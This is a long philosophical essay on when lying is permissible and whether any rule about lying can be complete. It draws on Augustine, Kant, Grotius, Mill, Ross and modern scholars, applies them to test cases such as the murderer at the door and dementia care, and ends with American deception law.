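# Rules for when lying is right, and whether they can ever be complete

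## What a rule about lying has to settle

Nearly every moral code has a rule against lying, and nearly everyone who accepts such a rule also accepts exceptions to it. Philosophers have argued about the exceptions since Plato, whose Socrates calls some lies useful against enemies. Augustine and Kant allowed no exceptions, while Samuel Johnson and John Stuart Mill allowed a few and tried to say which. More recent writers have asked whether anyone could list every exception, and what sort of thing a moral rule is if nobody can.

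In ordinary life the list of exceptions is certainly unfinished. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, reported on some ten years of discussions with different American groups, who nearly agreed only on the form of the rule. People say "Never tell a lie" firmly, especially to children, then begin to lower their voices as they add "except when" and a list of exceptions that ends in "etc." Lies that save an innocent life appeared on the list most often, lies that avoid giving offence almost as often, and lies that help one's career or finances fairly often.

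People who recited the same clause still disagreed about what it covered. They differed over whom one may lie to in order to spare their feelings, and over whether a job-seeker may lie only about things that she alone thinks irrelevant or also about things that anyone would call relevant. MacIntyre gave no sample and no counts, so this is one observer's impression. But the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom he quotes, had found "no real agreement" in the common sense of his own day about how far people owe each other the truth. MacIntyre also noted that some communities, among them Orthodox Jews and conservative Roman Catholics, have systematic and unambiguous answers. A society can evidently do without the "etc.", but that doesn't settle whether it can also get every case right.

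MacIntyre argued that children learn two rules about truth, in very different ways. They learn one, "Assert p, only if p is true", just by learning to talk, because to assert something is to put it forward as true. This rule has no exceptions or local variants. Anyone interpreting a foreign language has to assume that its speakers mostly follow it. Liars need it too, since a lie works only if the hearer believes the speaker is following it.

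Children learn the other rule by explicit instruction, perhaps at three or four, when an adult first catches them in a lie. Some cultures forbid all lies, while others permit or even require certain kinds, often protective ones, such as lies to religious persecutors, to witches, to the tax collectors of a foreign power, or to children and the dangerously ill when the truth might harm them. The exceptions vary because cultures differ over who needs protection and from what.

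Only the taught rule has exceptions to list. The rule of assertion still matters to the argument, because lying to a persecutor breaks it as much as lying to a customer does. Whether breaking it is always morally wrong is a separate question.

### Lying, deceiving and being honest

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, usually made to deceive someone. Philosophers dispute whether a lie must be intended to deceive, but the most widely accepted definition includes this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks that definition into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

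Whether the statement is in fact false makes no difference. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that Gris is somewhere else. As it happens Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, though he said something true and gave nobody a false belief about where Gris was. (By accident he even kept to the letter of MacIntyre's rule of assertion, which mentions only truth. An honest mistake breaks the letter of that rule and is no lie.)

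Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, by a lie or by any other means. Unlike lying, it has to succeed. People can deceive without words, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. They can also deceive by saying something true. For example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has misled John without lying to him, so a rule that covers only lies does not apply to her answer.

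Silence is harder to classify. Someone who hides a page of the newspaper so that a friend will not read about a distant earthquake keeps the friend ignorant but does not make him believe anything false. This is withholding information, though some philosophers use "deception" broadly enough to include it. Silence can even be a lie where a convention gives it a meaning. When Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California, kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions, the court took this as the answer "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

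Honesty is the trait or policy of not lying or deceiving where one ought not to. Avoiding lies is not enough to make someone honest. Vincent, in *Virtue Rules and Universalizable Rules*, imagines a proud thief who readily confesses to his crimes and brags about his skill at deceit. His confessions are true, but he is still not an honest man. The words "where one ought not to" also leave open when lying is wrong, which is the question a list of exceptions is supposed to answer, so "Be honest" doesn't help a person decide whether to lie this time.

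Trustworthiness is broader still. Others can rightly rely on a trustworthy person both to tell the truth and to show good will. A colleague who never says anything false, but faithfully passes on every cruel remark he hears, can be relied on only for the truth. People seem to consider both qualities when they judge character. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, found that people saw those who lied to help others as more moral than those who told the truth. This suggests that a person can lie and keep a reputation for goodness, and may sometimes improve it, though it does not prove that such liars deserve trust.

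### Standards, guides and reasons that drop out

People want a moral rule to be both a standard, which explains why an act is right or wrong, and a guide, which a person can follow when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may well explain what success in the market is, but it is useless to someone choosing shares. "Have a diversified portfolio" is advice an investor can act on.

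The same gap exists for rules about lying. Mill thought that lies do harm by weakening the trust on which civilisation and happiness depend. That may be an excellent explanation, but nobody in the middle of a conversation can measure how much one more lie would damage civilisation. An objection that refutes a rule as a standard may therefore not count against it as a guide. "Never lie to a patient" could be the right rule to teach in a hospital even if some lies to patients are right.

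A lie can also be permissible in more than one way. The reason against lying may still count but be outweighed by a stronger reason. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but still owes the friend a call. Or the reason may be cancelled, meaning that it does not count at all in this case. The fact that a remark would be funny is normally a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, which is a stronger claim than that the offence outweighs the humour.

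The philosopher Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu applies this to lying with Bluffing, a Taiwanese card game in which telling lies is part of the play. He argues that lying in the game is not wrong, and that the fact that a statement is a lie does not even count against it. Holists about reasons think that any reason can fail to count in some setting. Someone whose reason against lying was merely outweighed should have looked for a way to avoid the lie and may owe an explanation afterwards, whereas a Bluffing player owes nobody anything for lying. A bare list of permitted lies would include both cases without recording this difference.

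### What "complete" could mean

An enumerated rule set is a finite written list of rules and exceptions meant to give a verdict in every case. Asking whether such a list can be complete could mean asking any of three questions, which have different answers. For a case c, let v(c) be the correct verdict (lying is forbidden, permitted or required), and let r(c) be the verdict that follows from the written rules.

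On the weakest reading, the rules are complete if r(c) exists for every c. "Never lie" meets this test easily, and so does any list of exceptions that closes with "in all other cases, do not lie". MacIntyre's American rule fails it, because nobody can tell from an "etc." what the verdict is in an unlisted case. A few borderline cases remain where it is unclear what counts as a lie. For example, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both of them understand that Madam would rather not see him. Somebody has to decide whether that is a lie before any rule about lies applies to it.

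A stronger reading requires that r(c) = v(c) for every c, so that the rule gives the right verdict in every case. Most parties to the debate accept supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral fact. If supervenience holds, a table that paired every full description of a situation with its correct verdict would, in principle, meet this requirement. But defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that such a table would not be a principle, because it would be a gigantic list of cases joined by "or", full of irrelevant detail, and would explain nothing. Supervenience also doesn't guarantee that the table is finite. The open question on this reading is therefore whether any rule short enough to write down agrees with v everywhere.

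The most demanding reading also requires that the person using the rules can work out v(c) from them with what she knows and in the time she has. Suppose some utilitarian is right that one should lie exactly when lying leaves people happiest in the long run. That rule would agree with v in every case, but it would be nearly useless to someone who has four seconds to answer. On this reading, the rules can still leave room for judgement instead of giving a mechanical procedure, provided that people are able to make that judgement.

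### Six test cases

Any proposed rule has to cope with at least the following.

In the case of the murderer at the door, a man is hiding in his friend's house when someone who intends to kill him knocks and asks the friend whether he is inside. Silence would give the hidden man away, so the friend must either lie or tell the truth. The French writer Benjamin Constant published the case in 1797 and attributed to "a German philosopher" the view that the lie would be a crime. Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. According to Cambridge Blog's *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), Kant would never have discussed the example if Constant and his translator had not charged him with absolutism about truthfulness.

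A dying woman asks her doctor whether she will recover, and the doctor believes that the truth would spoil the time she has left. Johnson and Mill disagreed about whether it is right to lie to the gravely ill.

A colleague about to give an important presentation asks how his suit looks. It looks terrible, and he has nothing else to wear. The case comes from the psychologist Emma Levine's research for *Community standards of deception* (2022). Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie* describes a variant in which the colleague asks the day before, while there is still time to find another suit.

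A rule about lying should cover bluffing in games. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. A player might promise to support another's army, having already decided to attack it. Everybody at the table knew when they sat down that the game involved such lies. The rule should also cover a player who wins sympathy, and a truce, with a false story about a sick child at home.

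When an interviewer asks a woman why she left her last job, she says she resigned, though her employer dismissed her. This lie falls under the career clause that MacIntyre often heard, and his question about relevance applies to it. She may be the only one who thinks the dismissal is irrelevant to the new job, or any fair-minded person might agree with her.

*The widow with dementia.* Staller, Hillborg and colleagues (2026) shadowed ten assistant nurses in two Swedish nursing homes and report this case in *Care That Matters*. A confused resident had dressed to go out and asked, "Where is my husband?" The nurse replied that he was with their son at the cottage. Her husband had died several years earlier, and the family had not wanted her to know. In a common variant, the widow once knew of the death but has forgotten it, so the truth may be news to her each time she asks.

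The evidence is mixed on whether lies like the nurse's answer to the widow help or harm. Staller and colleagues concluded that such lies left residents more disoriented, particularly once they sensed that something was wrong. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, observed two hospital wards in the north-east of England for 338 hours and judged lies to be an effective intervention. However, they counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie, even addressing a retired ship's engineer as "Boss", so many of their 250 recorded lies are unlike the nurse's answer about the cottage. Care professionals may also favour telling the truth and still see it withheld. Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, surveyed 508 care managers in Japan, and about 83 per cent favoured telling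 a person with dementia that a husband or wife had died. Among those in favour who had faced the situation, about 44 per cent had seen the news disclosed in half of their cases or fewer.

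## Rules against lying that allow no exceptions

The simplest way to get rid of the "etc." is to allow no exceptions. Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and Kant all held that lying is always wrong, and Augustine and Kant applied the rule even to someone hiding a man from his pursuers. Some of their arguments are better than the rule's reputation suggests, but others assume what they are meant to prove.

### Augustine and Aquinas

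The theologian Augustine wrote one treatise on lying in about 395 and another some twenty-five years later. He wrote the second, *To Consentius, Against Lying*, to oppose some Catholics who wanted to expose the Priscillianists by pretending to be Priscillianists themselves. The Priscillianists were a Christian sect in Spain who thought it right to hide their beliefs by lying.

His shortest argument is that God's law is truth, whatever is against truth is unjust, and every lie is against truth. He concludes that no lie is just. Anyone who doesn't share his theology can reject the first premise. Even a believer might say that God's law can be true without requiring people to say only true things.

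Augustine's comparison of lying with other wrongs is harder to dismiss. He asked why, if a lie is right when it saves a life, adultery is not right when it saves one. Someone who would lie to save a life but would not commit adultery to save one has to explain the difference. She might answer that a lie is usually the lesser wrong and so takes less to justify. She would then be weighing wrongs against benefits, and Augustine wanted to know where she would stop.

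He also argued that such lies undermine trust. A Priscillianist whom a Catholic has converted by lying knows that Catholics lie for a good cause, so he can't tell whether they are also lying when they teach him doctrine. This argument doesn't depend on theology, and it applies to anyone who lies on principle and lets the principle become known.

In the case that troubled Augustine most, a sick man asks whether his only son is alive. The son is dead, and the news would probably kill the father. Silence would give the answer away, and "I don't know" would be as much a lie as "He lives". Augustine confessed that human feeling often overcame him in such cases. He still rejected the lie, arguing that telling the truth would no more be murder than a chaste man's refusal of a woman who then died of love for him. He added that once people allow this lie, they will gradually allow more until they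 have no limit left. He had some evidence for this, since learned men of his day were already laying down rules for when perjury was a duty. He was probably right that lists of exceptions tend to grow, though that doesn't show that the first exception was a mistake.

Augustine held that every lie is a sin, but that some are worse than others. He sorted lies into eight kinds, ending with the lie that hurts nobody and protects someone from bodily defilement. The closer a lie comes to this eighth kind, he thought, the less a person sins by telling it. Even a rule without exceptions can therefore come with a list that ranks how serious each breach is.

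MacIntyre reports that Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, thought it wrong to assert what one believes false, even with no intention to deceive anyone. Aquinas reasoned that words are by nature signs of thoughts, so using them to signify what one does not think is a misuse of speech. The usual objection is that people often put natural capacities to odd uses, such as walking on their hands, without wronging anyone, so Aquinas needs a further reason why misusing speech is a moral fault.

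### Constant's challenge and Kant's reply

Kant gave such a reason in his late ethics. A liar, he wrote, turns the capacity to communicate against its purpose and makes himself "a mere deceptive appearance of a human being". On this view, truthfulness is a duty to oneself, so lying violates it whether or not the lie harms anybody. Jens Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant and lying, quotes Kant's remark that anyone who argues from the harm done to others has proved a duty of benevolence, not of truthfulness.

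Kant's essay on the murderer, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, argues differently because he wrote it as philosophy of law. Allen Wood's introduction to the essay in the Cambridge edition dates Constant's French pamphlet to 1796 and the German translation to 1797. The translation's editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added a note naming Kant as the "German philosopher".

Constant agreed that telling the truth is a duty, but he thought it would make society impossible if people took it "singly and unconditionally", and he offered the case of the murderer as proof. He argued that when a true principle seems impossible to apply, it lacks a "middle principle" to connect it to the circumstances. His example was the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them. In a small community everyone can take part directly, but in a large nation the principle would be ruinous without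 a further principle that citizens may take part through representatives.

He then looked for the middle principle of truth-telling. He said that a duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so where there is no right there is no duty. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. The murderer therefore has no right to a true answer, and the friend has no duty to give one.

Constant's exception is attractive because it seems to follow from the duty itself. But his wording makes it too broad. A witness's true testimony injures a guilty defendant, yet a court surely has a right to hear it. Constant needed to specify which injuries count, but didn't.

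Kant objected to the phrase "a right to the truth". He argued that truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another, and that no one's will decides whether a statement is true. This objection is partly about wording, since Constant could have spoken of a right to a truthful answer. Kant's more important claim was that the lie wrongs humanity in general, because the liar does what he can to undermine trust in declarations, and all rights founded on contract depend on declarations. He conceded that the lie does no wrong to the murderer, who is forcing an answer unjustly.

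Kant also rejected Constant's use of middle principles. He held that they may spell out how a principle applies, as the principle of representation does, but may never make exceptions to it, because a principle with exceptions is no longer universal. If someone is asked whether he means to tell the truth and first wants time to consider possible exceptions, Kant considers him potentially a liar already.

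The best-known part of the reply is about who is responsible for the consequences of a lie. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend has in fact slipped away unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held that the householder must answer for this death, even in court, because neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had told the truth as he knew it. If he had told the truth and the friend had died, Kant thought the death would have been an accident for which the law could not blame him.

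Kant's argument here is about blame. It would be absurd as a prediction, because a true answer will usually lead the murderer to his victim. Kant held that people who do their strict duty are not responsible for what follows, while people who breach it are responsible for all of it. The argument therefore works only if the lie was already a breach of duty. If the lie was permissible, the liar is no more to blame for the unlucky meeting than the truthful man would have been for the murder.

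The argument from contracts has a similar gap, because one lie to a murderer does not visibly damage the practice of making contracts. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom MacIntyre quotes, observed that people tell an enormous number of lies "and yet social life goes on". Kant partly foresaw this objection and said that such a lie does wrong "formally", by violating the principle behind contracts, even if no contract suffers. But he was assuming that the principle forbids every lie, which Constant denied. Timmermann, writing on the Cambridge Blog, calls the argument from contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750.

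Kant's duty not to lie applies only to a man who has to say yes or no. As MacIntyre points out, it leaves the householder free to distract the murderer, trip him up or knock him down. Thomas De Quincey made Kant's position sound worse than it is when he came close to claiming that Kant would have the householder volunteer the hiding place. But if everything else fails, Kant still forbids the lie. Some admirers have tried to explain this verdict away. H. J. Paton put it down to bad temper in old age, while Allen Wood thinks Kant's sweeping statements on lying are exaggerations for moral effect. Timmermann points out that, on Wood's reading, Kant would be lying about the morality of lying in order to prevent lies.

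### Telling the truth in order to mislead

Defenders of the strict rule have usually had ways around the hard cases. Augustine told of Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Firmus said that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he held to this under torture. Augustine then made the case harder by supposing that the messengers ask whether the man is in one particular place, so that refusing to answer would reveal that he is there. His solution was to say, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." This reply is not available in Kant's case, where the murderer insists on a yes or a no.

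Another way to avoid lying is equivocation, which means choosing true words that the hearer will misunderstand. When the emperor Julian's men were pursuing St Athanasius up the Nile, they met him coming downstream, didn't recognise him, and asked whether Athanasius was close at hand. "He is not far from here," he said, and they hurried on. Kant did something similar in 1794, when King Friedrich Wilhelm II ordered him to stop distorting Christianity. Kant promised "as your Majesty's faithful subject" to give up lecturing and publishing on religion. After the king died in 1797, Kant explained that he had chosen the phrase carefully so that the promise would bind him only while the king was alive.

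Some Catholic moralists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries defended the doctrine of mental reservation. A speaker who had done something yesterday could say aloud "I did not do it" and silently add "today", and the whole thought would be true. Pascal, who opposed all lying, ridiculed the doctrine in his *Provincial Letters*, and Pope Innocent XI condemned its strict form in 1679. A silent addition can make any sentence true, so a rule against lying that permits such additions forbids nothing, even if it has no exceptions.

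Equivocation is more respectable because it depends on what the words publicly mean. Athanasius misled his pursuers with a true sentence, and Mary misled John with one when she told him that her ex-boyfriend had been ill. Most people would excuse Athanasius and blame Mary, but "never lie" doesn't explain the difference. According to MacIntyre, people in the strict tradition hold that no lie is ever justified "although some deceptions may be". They therefore need a second rule for deciding which deceptions are justified, and that rule has exceptions.

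### Changing what counts as a lie

Augustine recognised that a rule against lying depends heavily on how lying is defined. In *On Lying*, he imagined two men who know that robbers are waiting on a road, and a traveller who is about to set out and trusts neither of them. One man wants to protect the traveller, so he says the road is safe, expecting the traveller to disbelieve him and stay away. The other wants to betray him, so he truthfully warns him about the robbers, hoping the traveller will disbelieve him and take the road.

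Only the protector lied if lying means saying what one believes is false, and only the betrayer lied if it means speaking in order to deceive. If either feature is enough, both men lied, and if a lie needs both, neither did. Augustine left the definition open, but he was quite sure which man had sinned. The most widely accepted modern definition requires both features, so a man could send a traveller to the robbers with a true statement meant to deceive him and not break the rule "never lie".

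When a biblical hero seemed to lie, Augustine's fixed procedure was to show that the words were not a lie, or else conclude that nobody should imitate them. Abraham passed off his wife as his sister, but she was also his half-sister, so in Augustine's view he had only left something unsaid. Jacob told his blind father, "I am Esau, your first-born." Augustine called this "no lie, but a mystery", because it foretold how the younger people would take the place of the elder. He classed Jacob's words with metaphors and parables, which are not lies. He found no such excuse for Rahab of Jericho, who hid two Israelite spies and told the soldiers that they had left. He said that God rewarded her for her mercy and not for her lie.

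Augustine's account of Jacob is hard to accept. Jacob meant his father to believe that he was Esau, and a hidden meaning for later readers does not change that. Augustine kept his rule by adding a category to his definition of lying, and he added it because Jacob's case would otherwise have been an exception.

Some of the Greek church fathers held that an untruth told for a just reason is not a lie. Others permitted the same untruths but still called them lies. Lawyers later distinguished a *falsiloquium*, which is any false statement, from a *mendacium*, or lie in the blameworthy sense, which is a false statement that harms another person. *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness* (Timmermann 2025) shows that Kant accepted blameless untruths in his early lectures and rejected them in his later publications. In the 1770s he thought that a liar breaks a tacit agreement to exchange information, which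 allowed for untruths that break no such agreement. By 1797 he was arguing that every lie harms mankind, so the lawyers' condition about harm was unnecessary.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave the most developed definition of this sort in the seventeenth century. He held that people who converse owe one another a "liberty of judgement", and that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to it and is harmful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, this removes a good many cases:

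- Infants and the insane have no liberty of judgement to violate.
- A hearer can give up the right by open or tacit consent.
- A sick friend whom a falsehood comforts will be grateful for it, so it does him no harm.
- Rulers may have a superior right to speak falsely for the public good.
- Someone on the way to commit a terrible crime loses out to a right that is "much more cogent" in everyone's judgement.

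Grotius could sincerely say that lying is always wrong, but his definition of lying contains what anyone else would call a list of exceptions. The item about the more cogent right is open-ended and serves much the same purpose as the "etc." that MacIntyre heard from Americans.

In 1977, the philosopher Alan Donagan counted as lies only false statements made freely between fully responsible, rational people. His definition excludes statements made under threat and statements to children or to people whose minds are impaired by age or illness. Critics object that such definitions are too narrow, since it is plainly possible to lie to a murderer, whether or not one should. They also find the definitions too lax, because a falsehood that does not count as a lie may escape moral criticism altogether. For example, a nurse who tells a confused patient something false has not lied by Donagan's definition,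 so she has less reason to ask herself whether she could have answered differently.

MacIntyre concluded that the two sides may disagree about "very little of moral substance", because some people who forbid all lies define lying to exclude the same cases that others permit. He still thought the dispute was more than verbal, because those who allow some lies usually think of lying as a breach of trust, whereas those who allow none usually think of it as an offence against truth. This affects how they judge Athanasius. If lying is wrong because it betrays trust, a justified deception is no worse for being a lie, and his careful choice of words was pointless.

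### Three modern versions

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried in 1986 to derive a better answer from Kant's own principles. One of these, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle a person takes herself to be acting on. Korsgaard takes this to mean that a maxim must still achieve its purpose if everyone acts on it. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test because lenders would stop believing such promises if everyone made them.

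Lying to murderers seems to fail in the same way, since murderers would learn not to believe what people told them. Korsgaard replied that the murderer at the door normally hides his purpose. He assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so he expects a truthful answer even in a world where everyone lies to known murderers. The maxim is really to lie to a liar, and it still works when everyone follows it.

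*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) puts this reasoning into Isabelle, a program that checks logical proofs. A maxim is written (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for the sake of goal G." A person wills the maxim if she does A wherever C holds, and the maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when she wills it. A maxim that stops being effective when everyone wills it is prohibited. Assuming that nobody believes a statement which everyone makes falsely, Singh used the program to prove that ordinary lying is prohibited. She also used it to prove that the lie to the murderer is permissible.

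For the murderer, Singh wrote in three assumptions taken from Korsgaard's argument:

1. The murderer will believe the householder's answer.
2. Nobody believes a statement that they think is a lie.
3. If everyone follows a maxim, everyone believes that everyone else follows it.

Singh regards the last of these as the heaviest, but the finished proof uses none of them. Singh explains in a code comment that they are too weak to produce a prohibition. So the program confirms that the lie is permissible under these definitions, but not that Korsgaard's point about the murderer's concealment is the reason.

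The formal version also requires someone to judge which circumstances are morally relevant, a problem Singh leaves to future work. Without that judgement, a man's maxim could be to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe, and it would pass the test because hardly anyone would ever be in those circumstances. A person could avoid every exception to the rule by writing a sufficiently detailed maxim, but the list of exceptions would then be part of the description of the act.

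Korsgaard accepted that her permission to lie does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions, and thought that one should refuse to answer him. Timmermann objects on the Cambridge Blog that the murderer in the old versions of the story comes openly, with his sword drawn, and that Kant's householder is not able to refuse. It would also be strange if an honest murderer had a better claim to the truth than a deceitful one. Korsgaard did not claim that all of Kant's principles permit the lie. His Formula of Humanity, which requires people to treat others as ends and never merely as means, rules out deception more strictly, and she concluded that it gives a different answer from the formula that permits the lie.

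Seana Valentine Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, defended a strict rule on other grounds in *Speech Matters* (2014). People cannot see into one another's minds, she argues, so they depend on sincere assertion to learn what others think. A liar presents something as her belief when it is not, and this misuses a channel that everyone needs, even if the lie does no harm and deceives nobody. Shiffrin still lets the householder give a false answer. In some settings, she says, the presumption that speakers are sincere is suspended for good reasons that are publicly accessible. The murderer's purpose suspends it for information that would help him kill, so a false statement about where the friend is does not count as a lie. She limits the suspension because people need to be able to deal sincerely even with wrongdoers, for example to negotiate an end to a fight.

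Her account explains more than Grotius's because one idea covers both games and murderers. But it still depends on deciding which settings are suspended. For example, a job applicant might well argue that everybody knows interviews are one of them.

### What the rule costs

The entries below apply the definitions to the six test cases. Some are matters of judgement, because none of the three writers discussed dementia care or Diplomacy.

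| Case | Kant in 1797 | Grotius | Donagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer at the door | Lie | No lie: a stronger right prevails | No lie: the speaker is under threat |
| Dying woman and her doctor | Lie | No lie if she would be grateful | Lie if her mind is sound |
| Colleague's suit | Lie | No lie if he would be grateful | Lie |
| False promise of support in Diplomacy | Unclear | No lie: the players consented | Unclear |
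| Dismissed job applicant | Lie | Lie if it harms the employer | Lie |
| Widow with dementia | Lie | Probably no lie | No lie |

Kant's definition is the shortest and gives the harshest verdicts. Each time the widow asks, the nurse must either tell her that her husband is dead or find some true reply that puts her off. The rule is consistent and complete here, and a person who is sure enough of Kant's premises can accept the result. But most people are surer that the householder should lie than they are of any premise about contracts or the natural purpose of speech, so they have a reason to reject the premise.

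Grotius and Donagan avoid most of those verdicts, but their definitions are as hard to apply as the exceptions they replace. A woman with dementia may be lucid in the morning and confused by the afternoon. Her nurse has to decide on the spot whether she still has the liberty of judgement that makes a false answer a lie, and the rule "never lie" doesn't help with that decision.

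## Lists of permitted lies

Grotius built his exceptions into his definition of lying. Other writers state a rule against lying and then list the lies it allows. Philosophers' lists are mostly short and lawyers' are very long, while psychologists have tried to write down the list that ordinary people already use.

### Johnson, Mill, Sidgwick and Ross

Samuel Johnson gave his list in conversation in June 1784, and MacIntyre quotes it from James Boswell's biography. Johnson's general rule was that nobody should ever violate truth, because life is comfortable only when people can rely on one another's word. He said there must be "some exceptions" and gave one. If a murderer asks which way a man has gone, one may lie, because one is already obliged not to betray the man. Johnson would not allow lying to a sick man to avoid alarming him, and said, "You have no business with consequences; you are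 to tell the truth."

Johnson ranked the duty not to betray someone to a murderer above truthfulness, and the wish to spare a patient below it. This ranking accounts for both verdicts, but it doesn't help with a third case unless one knows how he arrived at it. MacIntyre asks what principle could have produced it, if not one about consequences. He also notes that Johnson defended truthfulness itself as a means to the comfort of life. In Boswell's account, Johnson also argued from consequences when he added that bad news might bring the illness to a crisis and so cure it.

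Mill's list in *Utilitarianism* looks more exact. He allowed a lie when withholding some fact would save a person "from great and unmerited evil" and only a denial could withhold it. His two examples were keeping information from a criminal and bad news from someone dangerously ill. So Mill excused the lie to the patient that Johnson condemned, although both men based the rule against lying on trust. He excused little else, and wrote that someone who lies for his own or another's convenience acts like one of mankind's worst enemies.

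Mill stated the exception because he thought an exception weakens trust least if people recognise it and, "if possible", define its limits (quoted in Alexander and Sherwin's *Deception in Morality and Law*, 2003). But he didn't finish defining them. He called this the "chief" exception, which implies that there are others, but he didn't name any. In a letter of 1867, he considered people who would put themselves in serious danger, perhaps of death, by telling the truth on a matter where it is important not to lie. He said that no general rule covers such cases independently of the circumstances. Yet they are very close to the case he did write a rule for, since his clause in *Utilitarianism* applies "especially" to saving someone else.

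Sidgwick set out to describe which lies common sense permits. He reported that most people thought kind lies to invalids justifiable, that lawyers might say what they knew to be false if their clients instructed them to, and that nobody hesitated to tell children "fictions" about things they were better off not knowing. He could not find a principle behind these permissions. Common sense did not seem to settle whether truthfulness is an absolute duty or a right of the hearer, which the hearer can forfeit or circumstances can suspend. The difference matters for any case not yet on the list, because if the hearer has a right to the truth, one has to ask what he did to lose it. An invalid, for example, has done nothing to forfeit that right.

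Sidgwick saw no alternative to "weighing the gain of any particular deception" against the damage that every lie does to mutual confidence. MacIntyre objects that Sidgwick had no single standard for weighing them. Sidgwick thought that a person can reasonably aim at everyone's happiness or at her own, and he found no rational way to choose when the two conflict. The dismissed job applicant's lie might be justified by one standard but not the other.

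Even the permission to lie to invalids may not have lasted. *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, a modern survey, found a clear majority against lying to patients, though some respondents supported telling them only part of the truth. Sidgwick had no survey, so he may have been wrong that his contemporaries accepted such lies. Or medicine may have changed, so that patients can now choose between treatments and have more use for the facts.

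W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), instead listed the considerations that bear on what one ought to do. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one settles the matter unless another outweighs it. They include keeping faith, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. He counted lying as a failure to keep faith, because he thought that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to tell the truth.

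Ross's list is much less likely to grow than Mill's. The murderer, the dying woman and the badly dressed colleague don't need separate entries, since in all three cases the implicit promise conflicts with a duty to help someone or not to harm them. Ross thought some duties usually outweigh others, and that not harming people generally comes before helping them. But he gave no rule for ranking them in every case. He held that people have to judge each case and may judge it wrongly, so a doctor who consults his list learns which duties to consider but still has to decide whether to lie.

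### What lawyers did with the list

Courts can't leave the decision to the doctor. Judges have had to rule on lies for centuries, often with a lot of money at stake, so their rules show what happens to a list of exceptions after long use. Alexander and Sherwin surveyed the American rules as they stood in 2003.

Early English law had a short list of forbidden deceptions, such as forgery and the use of false weights. An English judge said in 1703 that "we are not to indict one for making a fool of another", and lying to obtain property did not become a crime until the mid-1700s. Modern American law instead bans deception broadly and then makes exceptions. Someone who loses money through deception can sue whether the deceiver used a false statement, a half-truth, misleading conduct or, sometimes, silence. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, makes it a crime to obtain property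 by creating a false impression, including one about one's own intentions or state of mind.

Taken literally, that would make criminals of most people who have had a job interview. Alexander and Sherwin describe a candidate who wears a far better suit than usual, hides a headache, and professes an interest in Lincoln, Nebraska, and in municipal bond financing. Each is meant to mislead the employer about something the employer would pay for. Yet no prosecutor would bring the case, and the candidate would be very surprised to be charged.

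Some of the exceptions apply to a whole area of life. A man who obtains a woman's consent to sex by impersonating her husband commits rape, but obtaining it by falsely swearing that he loves her is not a crime. Perjury covers only false statements. A witness in a bankruptcy hearing, asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he left out that he had also had Swiss accounts himself. The Supreme Court held that he had not committed perjury. A seller who misled a buyer in the same way could be liable for fraud.

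Other exceptions come from the conditions a victim has to meet before a court will help. Usually the victim must have lost something, and judges don't always agree on what counts as a loss. In one California case, a man paid $4,000 for a fur coat as a present for a woman friend. The price was really $5,000, and she had secretly arranged with the shop to pay the rest. When he found out, he wanted his money back. Most of the judges let him return the coat because he had wanted the present to come from him alone. One judge dissented, arguing that the buyer would probably have accepted the arrangement if he had known.

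The victim must also have been justified in relying on the lie, and here the distinctions multiply. Suppose a seller says that goods he bought for $8,000 are "worth $10,000". To find out whether the buyer can sue, one needs to know that:

1. A false statement creates liability only if the buyer justifiably relied on it.
2. A buyer usually can't justifiably rely on the other side's opinions.
3. A claim about value counts as an opinion, even when the seller puts it as a fact.
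4. A buyer may rely on an opinion after all if the seller claims expertise or holds a position of confidence, or if the buyer is especially vulnerable.

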